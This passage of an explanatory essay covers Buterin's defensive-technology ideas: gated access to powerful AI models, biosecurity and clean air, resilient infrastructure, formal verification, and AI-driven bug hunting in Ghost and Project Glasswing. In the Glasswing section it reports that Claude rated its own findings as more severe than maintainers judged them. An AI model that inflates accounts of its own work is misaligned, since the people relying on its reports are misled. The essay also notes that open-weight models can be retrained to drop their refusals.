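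The government went further in June. According to TAG24's *US govt allows limited access to Anthropic's banned Mythos AI model*, the government found weaknesses in the safeguards of two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from them. Anthropic said it could not reliably do that, so it shut off both models for everyone. Two weeks later, the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to clients the government had individually approved.

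Any foreign hospital or security firm that depended on these models lost them overnight, even if it had done nothing wrong. The restrictions were temporary, and the weaknesses may have justified a pause, but Buterin wants to avoid this kind of dependence on a central authority.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model without applying for access, and nobody can recall the copies. A laboratory in Nairobi can use the model while keeping its data private, and can continue using it if the developer or a government later objects. An attacker can do the same, and can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

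Suppose a new model can find serious flaws that take defenders 12 months to fix, and a comparable open-weight model appears nine months later. If the developer publishes the first model immediately, attackers have 12 months to use the flaws. With trusted access, the chosen defenders start nine months early and are exposed for only three months. Everyone else starts when the open model appears and is exposed for the full 12 months, unless a supplier has already fixed the flaws for them. Early access is therefore most useful if it goes to defenders whose work protects many other people.

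Once an open model has caught up, restricting the older one achieves very little, and Ee and colleagues suggest promoting it among defenders instead. It is harder to decide whether to publish a model that is ahead of all others. Publishing GPT-Rosalind would remove the vetting that is its main safeguard. Defenders would also need time to manufacture and distribute any vaccine it helped them design, whereas they can send a software fix around the world in minutes. The case for publishing is therefore weaker for a leading biology model than for a leading bug-finding model.

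In 2023, Buterin himself wondered whether people might accept a complete ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with exceptions for medicine, if developers had to open-source everything below that level. This would prevent a monopoly on the permitted models, but a central authority would still have to set and enforce the limit.

### Limiting the gatekeeper's power

Staged release makes a gatekeeper's power more temporary. Ee and colleagues suggest admitting more defenders as the first ones fix existing flaws. OpenAI has widened access to GPT-Rosalind in stages. It opened access to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026 and offered sponsored access to academic laboratories in October. But OpenAI still decides who is eligible and when each stage begins.

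A deadline would limit that discretion. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles reports of software flaws, normally warns the software's maker first and publishes the flaw after 45 days, even if the maker has not fixed it. A fixed deadline would be too risky for a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, because the defences might not be ready in time. Developers could instead wait until the defences were ready, but somebody would then have to judge when that was.

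A neutral gatekeeper could make those judgements instead of the developer. It would need published rules, experts who do not work for the company, and a duty to give reasons and hear appeals. It would also need protection from governments, and the Mythos episode shows how hard that would be. Buterin's proposed emergency pause for AI hardware divides power by requiring three international bodies to agree. It also prevents favouritism, because permission applies to every machine or none. Trusted access could require several bodies to agree, but it cannot apply equally to everyone, because its purpose is to admit some users and not others.

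Another option is to share what the model can do without sharing the model itself. Ee and colleagues propose that a government or other trusted operator could keep a very capable hacking system under tight control and use it to test other organisations' defences. A hospital would get a list of its weaknesses without needing the skill to run the system or permission to own it. In a similar commercial effort, OpenAI says in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that it is building its cyber models into security products many organisations already use. Both methods reach more people, but they leave the hospital dependent on whoever runs the model.

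That dependence is more serious when what the defender makes still needs the model after it is built. If a team uses GPT-Rosalind to design a vaccine and publishes the design, other people can make the vaccine even if OpenAI later withdraws the team's access. A security service that needs the model every day would stop working if it lost access.

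## Protection against pandemics and broken supply lines

After a team publishes a vaccine design, somebody still has to make and deliver the doses, and the disease spreads in the meantime. This delay is one of several reasons defence is usually harder than attack in biology.

### Why biology favours attackers

Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, studied the problem in *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025). They found five asymmetries, which the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange summarises in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*. Four of them favour attackers:

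- Speed of spread: a pathogen copies itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute vaccines and drugs.
- Cost: a small amount of something harmful is much cheaper to make than billions of vaccine doses.
- Number of threats: more than 1,500 known pathogens infect humans, and an attacker needs only one of them.
- Price of failure: attackers can keep trying until somebody stops them, but defenders may not be able to afford a single pandemic.

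Defenders have the advantage in knowledge and materials. They have more money and better laboratories, and can mostly work openly, while attackers have to hide. Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) warns that this advantage could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper and AI helps more people use it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a later RAND report's lead author said in August 2026 that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

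The asymmetries mostly apply to an attacker who doesn't care who gets ill, unlike a government that fears the disease would spread back to its own people.

They also apply much more to vaccines than to clean air. An air filter is already running when a new virus arrives, and it removes most airborne particles whatever they contain. It doesn't have to be perfect either, because an outbreak shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Filtering the air in so many rooms would still be expensive, but the filters may also prevent colds and flu, which gives people a reason to buy them even if there is never an attack.

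### Finding an outbreak early

Most existing methods detect only pathogens that scientists already know, as Grimm points out in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*. Metagenomic sequencing avoids this limitation by reading fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Software then compares the fragments with known genomes and can flag a new virus, or a familiar one with foreign genetic code inserted into it.

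Sewage is a convenient sample because people contribute to it whether or not they feel ill or see a doctor. A US network called CASPER collected 1,206 sewage samples from 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025, according to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026). The non-profit SecureBio, one of the partners, says all 1.3 trillion sequencing reads are public, so other groups can search them without permission.

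The main technical difficulty is that a respiratory virus may supply only a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage, which is full of other microbes. Laboratories have to read a lot of that material to find the virus, which is expensive. SecureBio has therefore scaled up its collection of nasal swabs, and has worked with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on sewage from aircraft, since travellers are an obvious group to watch. However, success can depend more on how much other microbes obscure the virus than on whom researchers sample, as *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) explains.

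A detection system's speed matters as much as its sensitivity. Suppose infections in a city of a million people double every three days, and a system can detect the virus once 2,000 people have had it. The system can then detect it about 33 days after the first infection. If collecting, sequencing and checking the sample takes another ten days, about 20,000 people will have had the virus by the time anybody sees the result.

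Once a monitoring system detects a possible threat, somebody has to decide what to do. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a system finds an unfamiliar respiratory virus in the sewage of three large American cities. The virus's sequence differs by 15% from known flu strains, and an AI model flags it as a possible new threat. The data are ready within 24 hours, but it is unclear who should rule out contamination, what result should trigger which response, who has the authority to act, or what to tell the public.

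One of Buterin's complaints about Covid was that health authorities were slow to admit problems. Early detection can be fairly decentralised, and public data would let independent scientists challenge an authority that was slow again. But much of the response, such as closing airports or ordering a million tests, still depends on governments.

### Tracing an engineered pathogen

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin worries that engineered plagues are "unattributable", meaning that someone could release a virus and nobody could tell who made it. Moulange wants to develop forensic tools that recognise engineered sequences and trace them to a region or even a specific laboratory, with enough certainty to satisfy a court. He argues that attackers will be more cautious if they expect investigators to find them, and that the tools give them no advantage.

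Moulange contrasts them with protein design, which won its pioneers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The same methods can produce a protein that makes a disease worse about as easily as one that blocks it. Moulange calls protein design neutral, but neutral tools are not enough in a field that already favours attackers. Even if both sides get better designs, vaccine developers still have to make billions of doses, while a pathogen spreads by itself.

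Tracing an attack to its source could plausibly deter attackers, but nobody has tested whether it does. It should work best on governments and organised groups that have something to lose, and worst on somebody who expects to die in the attack. Confidently blaming the wrong enemy could also be disastrous if a country retaliated, so it would be worth some delay to publish the methods and let several countries check the result.

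RAND's 2026 roadmap, as Axios describes it, treats preparedness as another form of deterrence. An attacker has less reason to choose a weapon that will probably fail. This might discourage even someone who doesn't fear punishment, and it doesn't depend on correctly identifying who was responsible for an attack.

### How much clean air helps

The Wells–Riley formula gives a rough estimate of how much cleaner indoor air reduces infection:

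**P = 1 − exp(−Iqpt/Q)**

*P* is each person's risk of infection, and *I* is the number of infected people in the room. Each infected person breathes out *q* infectious doses an hour. A dose is the amount that infects about 63% of the people who inhale it. *p* is how much air a person breathes each hour, *t* is the time they spend in the room, and *Q* is how much clean air the room gets each hour.

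In this example, one infected person in a 200 m³ classroom breathes out 50 doses an hour. The others stay for two hours and each breathe 0.5 m³ of air an hour. One air change an hour supplies 200 m³ of clean air an hour, so each person's risk of infection is 1 − exp(−50/200), or about 22%. Six air changes an hour reduce it to about 4%. The table also shows the expected number of infections among 29 other people, and the risk if the infected person breathes out 500 doses an hour.

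| Air changes an hour | Risk at 50 doses an hour | Infections among 29 others | Risk at 500 doses an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 6.4 | 92% |
| 6 | 4% | 1.2 | 34% |
| 12 | 2% | 0.6 | 19% |
| 60 | 0.4% | 0.1 | 4% |

The first few air changes provide most of the benefit in an ordinary case, but not when someone sheds a lot of virus. An interview in Open Access Government's *Revolutionising indoor air quality to stop pandemics with Germicidal Ultraviolet GUV technology* (2025) suggests that people can breathe out hundreds of doses an hour, and recommends about one air change an hour for each dose. This very strict standard would reduce everybody's risk in this classroom to 0.5%, however much virus the infected person shed.

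The formula assumes that the virus mixes evenly through the room, that everyone is equally susceptible, and that the amount of virus in the air has already levelled off. The last assumption exaggerates the benefit of more air changes for a short visit. If the air is clean when the infected person arrives, the virus takes time to build up, so the risk is about 13% instead of 22% with one air change, and still about 4% with six.

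The assumption that air mixes evenly is less accurate for people sitting close together, and cleaning a room's air does little for someone who is being coughed on. In a hotel experiment, people with flu infected none of the volunteers who shared their rooms. CIDRAP's *Hotel experiment suggests air mixing can help curb flu transmission* reported that rapid mixing may have broken up the concentrated plumes of breath, though the volunteers' existing immunity might also explain the result.

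### What happened in care homes and classrooms

Real-world trials have been much less impressive than the formula suggests. British researchers compared 48 care homes given HEPA filters, which remove very fine particles, with 47 homes without them. The trial followed more than 1,100 residents between 2021 and 2024 and found no evidence that the filters reduced winter respiratory infections.

CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* reported strong criticism of the trial. The researchers counted homes as compliant if the filters ran at least 20% of the time, and staff mostly used the quietest setting. Two outside experts calculated that the filters changed the air only once or twice an hour, while the CDC recommends five changes. A filter that provides 1.5 air changes per hour but runs a fifth of the time adds an average of 0.3 per hour. The trial therefore provides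 little evidence about the effect of well-cleaned air. It is still useful evidence about what happens when busy care homes are simply given purifiers, as many governments would do.

In 2025, Mass General Brigham's *HEPA purifiers alone may not be enough in schools* reported that purifiers did not reduce the overall amount of virus in American classrooms either.

Germicidal ultraviolet (UV) light damages microbes so that they can't infect anyone. Conventional lamps can harm skin and eyes, so installers keep the light near the ceiling or inside a box. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of such devices in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. The researchers switched the devices on and off in six-week periods and recorded 227 infections with the lights on and 248 with them off.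 The infection rate was 9% lower with the lights on, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. An analysis of the trend over 110 weeks found a statistically significant reduction of 12%, but the researchers chose that analysis after extending the trial. They had designed the trial to detect a 50% reduction, so it was likely to miss a smaller one. The devices also couldn't protect residents from infections they caught in their bedrooms.

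Far-UVC is a newer kind of germicidal light. Its shorter wavelength barely penetrates skin or the surface of the eye, so lamps can shine it through a whole room while people are there. In a room-sized test chamber in 2022, it removed 98.4% of airborne bacteria, the equivalent of 184 air changes an hour, according to Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*. If lamps achieved that rate in the classroom example, each of the others would have only about a 1% risk of infection, even with somebody shedding 500 doses an hour.

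The first care-home results for far-UVC lamps look impressive but are hard to believe. In *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) followed 635 residents of 12 Danish homes for six months. The home with lamps in its common rooms had 88% fewer hospital-treated infections than homes without lamps, after adjusting for age. Adding lamps should not make the benefit much smaller, but the home that also had them in residents' bedrooms had only 31% fewer infections, a result compatible with anything from a large reduction to a doubling.

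Only one home received each treatment, and the researchers did not assign the treatments at random. The home with the best result cleaned its common rooms every day, while the other home with lamps cleaned them once a week. The count also included urinary infections, which clean air is unlikely to prevent. The company that made the lamps is among the authors' listed affiliations. Kristensen and colleagues call the findings preliminary and want a randomised trial.

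They also measured ozone, a gas that far-UVC lamps produce and that can irritate the lungs. In early tests, ozone levels were too low for their instrument to detect, but they plan to report more thorough measurements separately.

A French trial of germicidal UV should be more reliable. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes 848 devices in 12 nursing homes, some with hidden filters that block the light. Staff can't tell which devices have the filters, and each home has one winter with the light and one without. The second period was due to end in April 2026.

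### Paying for clean air

Filters and far-UVC lamps now cost about the same in a small room, but far-UVC is much cheaper in a large room. In *Contra Binder on far UVC and filtration*, Kaufman compared the cheapest purifier he considered with a $500 far-UVC lamp over 11,000 hours of use. At full power, each cost $53 for one additional air change an hour in a 30 m² room. But purifiers are noisy at full power and people unplug them, so he also estimated the cost of running them at half speed.

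| Room | Purifier at half speed | Far-UVC lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m², 2.5 m ceiling | $106 | $53 |
| 240 m², 2.5 m ceiling | $848 | $230 |
| 240 m², 6 m ceiling | $2,035 | $316 |

At the half-speed price, five extra air changes in the 200 m³ classroom would cost about $1,400 over five years, or $9 a year for each of 30 people. This is cheap if it prevents even a few days of illness. Cleaning the air is much less affordable in Nigeria, where the lamp costs about nine times the monthly minimum wage, according to one reader of Kaufman's essay. Kaufman recommended a filter there instead, because it also removes dust and pollution, but a filter would still cost nearly two months' pay at that wage.

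The figures for far-UVC also depend on the microbe. Kaufman used the median result for 25 bacteria and viruses, 11.6 air changes an hour in the small room, but the results ranged from 0.4 to 44. A lamp might therefore do very little against an unusually resistant pathogen, whereas a filter's performance depends mainly on particle size. It might make sense to use both in large public rooms.

Unlike most medical technologies, far-UVC doesn't need a regulator's approval. Buterin complains that America's drug regulator delays useful treatments, but a member of the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity argues in Works in Progress that the lack of a regulator has slowed far-UVC. Anyone can buy a lamp, but no trusted body has confirmed that it works. A manufacturer that paid for a large trial would also help its competitors, so none has a good reason to pay for one.

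Balvi's grants for air cleaning are meant to address this public-goods problem. Blueprint is awarding about $1 million for studies of how well far-UVC works in real-world settings, according to UNMC's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025). That is a small sum, given that the results could affect spending on millions of buildings.

### Masks and tests

Masks can protect people in situations where clean air helps least, such as when a nurse leans over a patient. If a well-fitting mask lets through a tenth of the infectious particles, the risk in the classroom with one air change falls from 22% to about 2.5%. If the infected person wears one too, the risk falls to about 0.25%.

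Few people wear masks consistently. During Covid, Jason Abaluck and colleagues ran a trial in Bangladesh in which promoting masks raised proper use from 13% to 42% of people. Confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. Most of the masks were surgical or cloth, which fit less tightly than respirators, so the trial is a poor guide to what good respirators could do.

According to Longterm Wiki, Blueprint Biosecurity concluded in 2024 that industry could not make enough high-quality respirators for a future pandemic. The group is interested in stockpiles and in reusable respirators, which cost more to buy but can last for months. A hospital that already owns reusable respirators does not have to compete for disposable masks when demand surges.

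Tests help only if people act on the results in time. Researchers in Toronto randomly assigned PCR machines, which copy a virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect, to some of 20 nursing homes. CIDRAP's *Point-of-care respiratory virus testing in nursing homes could prevent hospital transfers* reported that homes with the machines sent fewer residents to emergency departments during the 2024–25 winter but did not have fewer or smaller outbreaks. A faster result helps a doctor choose a treatment, but by the time a resident has symptoms and takes a test, the virus may already have spread.

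### Vaccines within weeks

In 2023 Buterin wanted the world to be able to make a vaccine widely available within a month of a pandemic starting. People would make it locally from open-source instructions and take it as a mist or nasal spray, so they wouldn't need a nurse or a needle.

Vaccines now take longer to test and manufacture than to design. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but trials and manufacturing took up most of the time before regulators authorised the first messenger-RNA vaccines that December. Regulators already let companies update flu vaccines each year without repeating the largest trials, and they could do something similar for other vaccines made by well-tested methods. A vaccine against a new kind of virus would still need more checking, because a rare side effect may not appear until thousands of people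 have received it.

Local production is also difficult because a hospital would need pure ingredients, sterile equipment and a way to check every batch, as well as a recipe. In 2022, India and China approved Covid vaccines taken through the nose or mouth, so needle-free vaccines are possible, but there is little evidence that they stop people from infecting others.

Money is another obstacle. Moulange gives the example of GlaxoSmithKline, which spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine before largely setting it aside for a shingles vaccine that used the same technology. Shingles patients in rich countries can pay more. Governments can fund what companies won't, but they can also withdraw that funding. In August 2025, the US health department began to wind down 22 messenger-RNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. This supports Buterin's case for many funders, though few private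 donors could replace a sum that large.

Clean air and masks would make a slow vaccine more useful, because fewer people would be infected before it arrived. If infections double every five days, one case could lead to about a million in 100 days. If these measures stretched the doubling time to ten days, one case would lead to about a thousand over the same period.

### Buterin's imagined outbreak of 2042

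In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines how all these defences might work together in 2042. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, give a 60% chance that a new virus will cause at least 10,000 cases. Scientists identified its sequence the day before. Most people do nothing yet, because filters and ventilation protect them. People with weak immune systems use an AI assistant that recommends places with clean air. Others put on a mask if their pocket air tester beeps, and stay at home if they test positive. Only 60% of people follow this advice, but the outbreak is over in two months.

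| Buterin's 2042 | The position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sewage monitoring has already helped stop two possible pandemics | CASPER has published data from 27 American sites, but it is unclear who should act on an alarm |
| A pocket tester can detect a new virus after a software update | Researchers are developing sensors for classrooms |
| Most buildings have good filters and ventilation | Care homes in a major trial often ran their filters too little |
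| Instructions for a vaccine arrive within weeks, and any modern medical facility can make it | Balvi's most advanced open vaccine, against Covid, is still entering trials |

The air tester may be the furthest from being ready. CU Anschutz's *CU experts tapped for indoor air quality improvement initiative* describes a sensor that sends an electrical signal when it detects the genetic material of a target microbe. The project team plans to test its system in classrooms across the United States. But this kind of sensor probably needs a new physical component for each new target, so a software update would not be enough.

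The 60% figure is also optimistic. Suppose those who follow the advice infect 80% fewer people than they otherwise would. Total transmission then falls by 48%, which ends the outbreak only if each infected person would otherwise have infected fewer than about 1.9 others. The original Covid strain had a number around three, so clean air would first have to prevent more than a third of infections. For measles, the number is at least 12, and clean air would have to prevent about 84%. No trial has shown an effect that large in ordinary buildings, so people in Buterin's story would sometimes still need stricter measures.

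### Food, power and communications

Hospitals, vaccine factories and air filters stop working without electricity, and staff can't come to work if they have no food. Buterin suggests that the self-sufficient technology people would need to live on Mars could also help them survive a disaster on Earth.

Storing food is a simple way to prepare for broken supply lines. Switzerland requires companies to keep three or four months' supply of staples such as grain, sugar and cooking oil. These stocks would cover shortages from a blocked port or a bad harvest, but smoke from a nuclear war could reduce harvests for years. Survivors would then need crops that tolerate cold and weak sunlight, and farmers would need seeds, fuel and fertiliser to grow them.

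On 28 April 2025, a blackout across Spain and Portugal stopped trains and card payments, and many mobile-phone masts failed when their batteries ran out. Most rooftop solar systems switch themselves off when the grid fails, partly to protect people repairing the lines. To have power in a blackout, a household with panels also needs a battery and equipment that can safely disconnect the house from the grid. Fitting panels with this equipment at a clinic or water pumping station would probably save more lives than fitting the same number of panels elsewhere.

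Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, is one of Buterin's examples of resilient infrastructure. A user in Ukraine needs only a small dish and power, so Russia can't cut the connection by destroying a local cable or phone mast. Soldiers, hospitals and families have relied on it.

Starlink's owner can still refuse service. In 2022 Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea so that it could attack the Russian fleet with drone boats. Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He may have been right to fear escalation, but he was making a decision about another country's defence, and Ukrainians could not vote him out or appeal. A technical fault can also cut service. In July 2025, a software failure took Starlink offline worldwide for about two and a half hours, including along the Ukrainian front.

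Starlink therefore does well on defence but badly on decentralisation, even though its users and dishes are spread across a whole country. A second satellite network would reduce dependence on Musk, but Starlink's rivals have far fewer satellites. Towns can also keep radios that work without any company's permission. These carry much less data than Starlink, but a doctor can use one to ask the next hospital for blood.

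## Software security: finding flaws and fixing them

A hospital with food, power and a working radio may still have to turn patients away if criminals lock its computers. Buterin is more hopeful about defending software than about most other kinds of defence.

### How each defence limits an attacker

Most large programs contain flaws that nobody has found, so one defence is to limit what an attacker can do with them. **Isolation**, or sandboxing, runs each program in its own compartment with only the files and permissions it needs. On a modern phone, a game that an attacker has taken over normally can't read a banking app's data. To reach that data, the attacker needs a second flaw, in the isolation itself. If the attacker has a 10% chance of taking over the game and, independently, a 10% chance of breaking the isolation, the risk to the bank account falls from 10% to 1%.

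Software that isolates programs from one another can have flaws too. The flaws that Anthropic (2026) has found with its AI models and made public include a serious one in Firecracker, which Amazon built to keep its cloud customers' programs apart.

A **secure chip** keeps encryption keys in separate hardware that the phone's main processor can't read. It also limits how many times someone can guess the PIN. A thief who gets ten tries at a random six-digit PIN has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, whereas a computer with unlimited tries could soon work through all million combinations. But malicious software that controls the phone may still be able to use the chip to approve a payment, and users have to trust whoever made the chip. Buterin therefore wants hardware that outsiders can inspect.

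**Formal verification** means proving mathematically that code meets its specification, a precise statement of what the code should do. Testers can try only some inputs, because even a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs. A proof covers all of them. A small program can check each step of the proof, so people can rely on it without trusting the person or AI that wrote it.

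Proofs used to take far too much work for most software. In 2009, Australian researchers announced a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, a proof for a program with ten million lines would take about 23,000 person-years.

A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls are different colours, without telling him which is red. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, so her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't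 know which ball is red.

Computers do something similar with mathematical puzzles. A phone could prove, without disclosing a name or date of birth, that a government has certified its owner as over 18. Hackers can't steal birth dates from a website that never collects them. But the proof can't show that a teenager hasn't borrowed the phone, and a bug in the proof software might make it accept a false claim. Buterin considers this software one of the best uses for formal verification, according to Particle.news' *Buterin Says AI-Assisted Formal Verification Could Be Software’s Final Form*.

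### Proving that a whole program is secure

In September 2026, Buterin answered Liron Shapira, an investor and commentator on AI risk, who expected AI hacking to undermine Bitcoin. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* quotes him calling cybersecurity "naturally defense-favoring once people get their shit together". He argued that if AI can prove major mathematical theorems, it can also prove that a complicated program is secure.

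Because proofs took so much work, developers usually verified only the parts of a program they considered critical. An attacker could then get in through a part they left out. Buterin thinks AI makes it practical and necessary to verify the whole program, and he wants to extend the method to operating systems and hardware. Ethereum's developers plan to work this way over the next few years.

People would still have to check that the specification describes the right behavior. If a program has 100,000 lines and its specification has 1,000, they have a hundredth as much to read. But Buterin accepts that a specification can run to more than 1,000 lines and still miss something important. According to *Buterin'den kriptoda yapay zeka korkusuna yanıt*, a Turkish report on the same post, he expects proofs to help most with messaging, sandboxes and cryptography, and less with user interfaces, where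 the specification can be as long as the code. It is much easier to state mathematically that only the recipient can read a message than that users will understand what they are approving.

EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* describes a more modest design that Buterin had suggested in May, with a small verified core and less important programs in sandboxes around it. This proposal is easier to defend for now, because proving the core and the sandboxing correct would limit the damage from mistakes elsewhere. Nethermind, which builds such proofs, admits in *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* that for most software, proving the code correct still costs more than it saves. The admission is credible because the company has an interest in selling proofs, though AI may change the cost quickly.

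One of the flaws that Anthropic found was a memory error in a widely used program for ML-DSA, one of the quantum-resistant methods that NIST published in 2024. The error came from a programmer's mistake in turning the mathematics of ML-DSA into code, not from the mathematics itself. A proof about the code could have ruled out that mistake. Proofs offer less protection against faulty hardware. In 2018, researchers revealed that a processor flaw called Spectre could leak secrets even from programs whose code was correct.

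Proofs will also take years to reach the software that hospitals and banks already run. Until then, defenders have to find its flaws one at a time.

### From a discovery to an attack

Ghost is free software for running blogs and news sites, with more than 100,000 active installations. Anyone can ask a Ghost site for a list of articles by sending it a filter. Ghost did not clean these filters properly, so an attacker could hide a database command in one and read the whole database, including the key that gives its holder administrator control of the site.

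HackingPassion, a security blog, reports that the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini chose Ghost because nobody had found a critical flaw in it that an outsider could exploit without logging in. Anthropic's Claude found such a flaw in 90 minutes and extracted the administrator's key. Anthropic told Ghost's developers on 16 February 2026, and they released a fix three days later.

| Stage | What happened with Ghost | How attackers can get ahead |
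|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Claude found the flaw in 90 minutes | They find it first, perhaps with a similar model |
| Checking | Claude took the key, which showed that the flaw was real | The people who check reports have too many of them |
| Reporting | Anthropic told the developers on 16 February | The report waits in a queue |
| Repair | The developers released a new version on 19 February | The developers are busy or unpaid |
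| Installation | Many sites were still running the old version in May | They study the repair to locate the flaw, then look for sites without it |

The first attacks came on 7 May, according to Intertec Systems' *CVE-2026-26980 Ghost Exploited to Hijack 700+ Sites for ClickFix Attacks*. Attackers took the keys from sites that had not updated, then inserted malicious code into those sites' articles. The code showed readers fake messages meant to trick them into infecting their own computers. ThaiCERT's *Critical SQL Injection Vulnerability in Ghost CMS Exploited to Inject Malicious Scripts* (2026) reports more than 700 affected sites, including those of universities and cybersecurity firms.

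Defenders therefore had an 11-week lead and still lost hundreds of sites at the last stage. They may not get 11 weeks next time. New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, warns that AI is shortening the time between a flaw's publication and the first attacks on it.

Even the dates in this well-documented case are uncertain. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR · TryGhost/Ghost* (2026) credits the discovery to a later model, Mythos Preview, and gives 8 May as the date of the report to the developers, 11 weeks after the repair. Anthropic probably entered an old discovery into a new tracking system, but its dates can't be used to measure how quickly Ghost's developers responded.

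### Project Glasswing

Ghost's developers had one urgent report to deal with, while Project Glasswing, the largest live test of AI for software defence, has produced thousands. When the project began on 7 April 2026, roughly 50 organisations got Mythos Preview, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in credits for using the model and pledged $4 million to open-source security groups.

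After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first *Project Glasswing* update (2026). Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an expansion to about 150 more organisations.

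The Firefox result is encouraging, but it also shows how much earlier searches had missed, even though Mozilla has paid security staff and had used AI on the same browser only months before. If a better model can find ten times as many flaws, the next one may find still more, and attackers will eventually have access to it too.

#### How many flaws have been fixed?

Most of the partners' work is private, so outsiders can't check the 10,000 figure. Anthropic's public data cover a separate effort, in which it scans open-source software itself and reports flaws to each project's maintainers. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 reported findings and 217 marked fixed. That is about 0.6%, which VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity called a "staggering failure".

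The 37,966 figure counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every crash or suspected flaw that the company's models produced, before anybody checked them. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and counted 629 as patched. A mailing-list post, *Anthropic posted a blog yesterday giving an update on their Project Glasswing* (2026), quotes the same counts for May.

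| Anthropic's figures for open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch has doubled, but the number still waiting has nearly tripled. Between May and November, maintainers patched about three a day while Anthropic reported about 21. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived. Anthropic sent 3,225 of those reports without an independent check, so some will turn out to be wrong or trivial.

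VulnCheck took its lower figure of 217 from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings individually. The dashboard total is higher, probably because Anthropic publishes a finding's full history only after giving the maintainer time to respond. VulnCheck also counted 15 new fixes between early September and November, while the dashboard total rose from 421 to 629.

Both figures leave out most of the flaws that Glasswing's partners fix in their own products. In May, Anthropic's total was 97 although Mozilla alone had already fixed 271 flaws, so that total can't have included most of Mozilla's fixes. Anthropic may also miss repairs that maintainers make without announcing them, and it doesn't count a flaw that somebody patched before Anthropic's report arrived. But a patch counts as soon as the maintainer releases it, even if hardly anyone installs it. The flaw in Ghost would have counted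 as fixed while attackers were using it on 700 sites.

VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers are using, so it has a commercial reason to play down a rival source of discoveries. It also seems to have misread the rise in findings marked as duplicates, from two to 1,670 in two months. Garrity took the rise as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic delayed. But Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that describes the same bug as another of its own findings, so the rise mostly reflects Anthropic tidying its records.

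*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, September 2026) has better evidence that Claude exaggerates how serious its discoveries are. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data for many other programs, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, and confirmed only six, all of low severity. Anthropic says that outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but it counts duplicates and bugs that nobody intends to fix as confirmed.

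Anthropic has commercial interests too, since it sells the model that finds the flaws. Responding to the May figures in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without seeing the details. Still, even if only half of the partners' 10,000 flaws were rated correctly, the partners would have found about 5,000 serious ones in a month.

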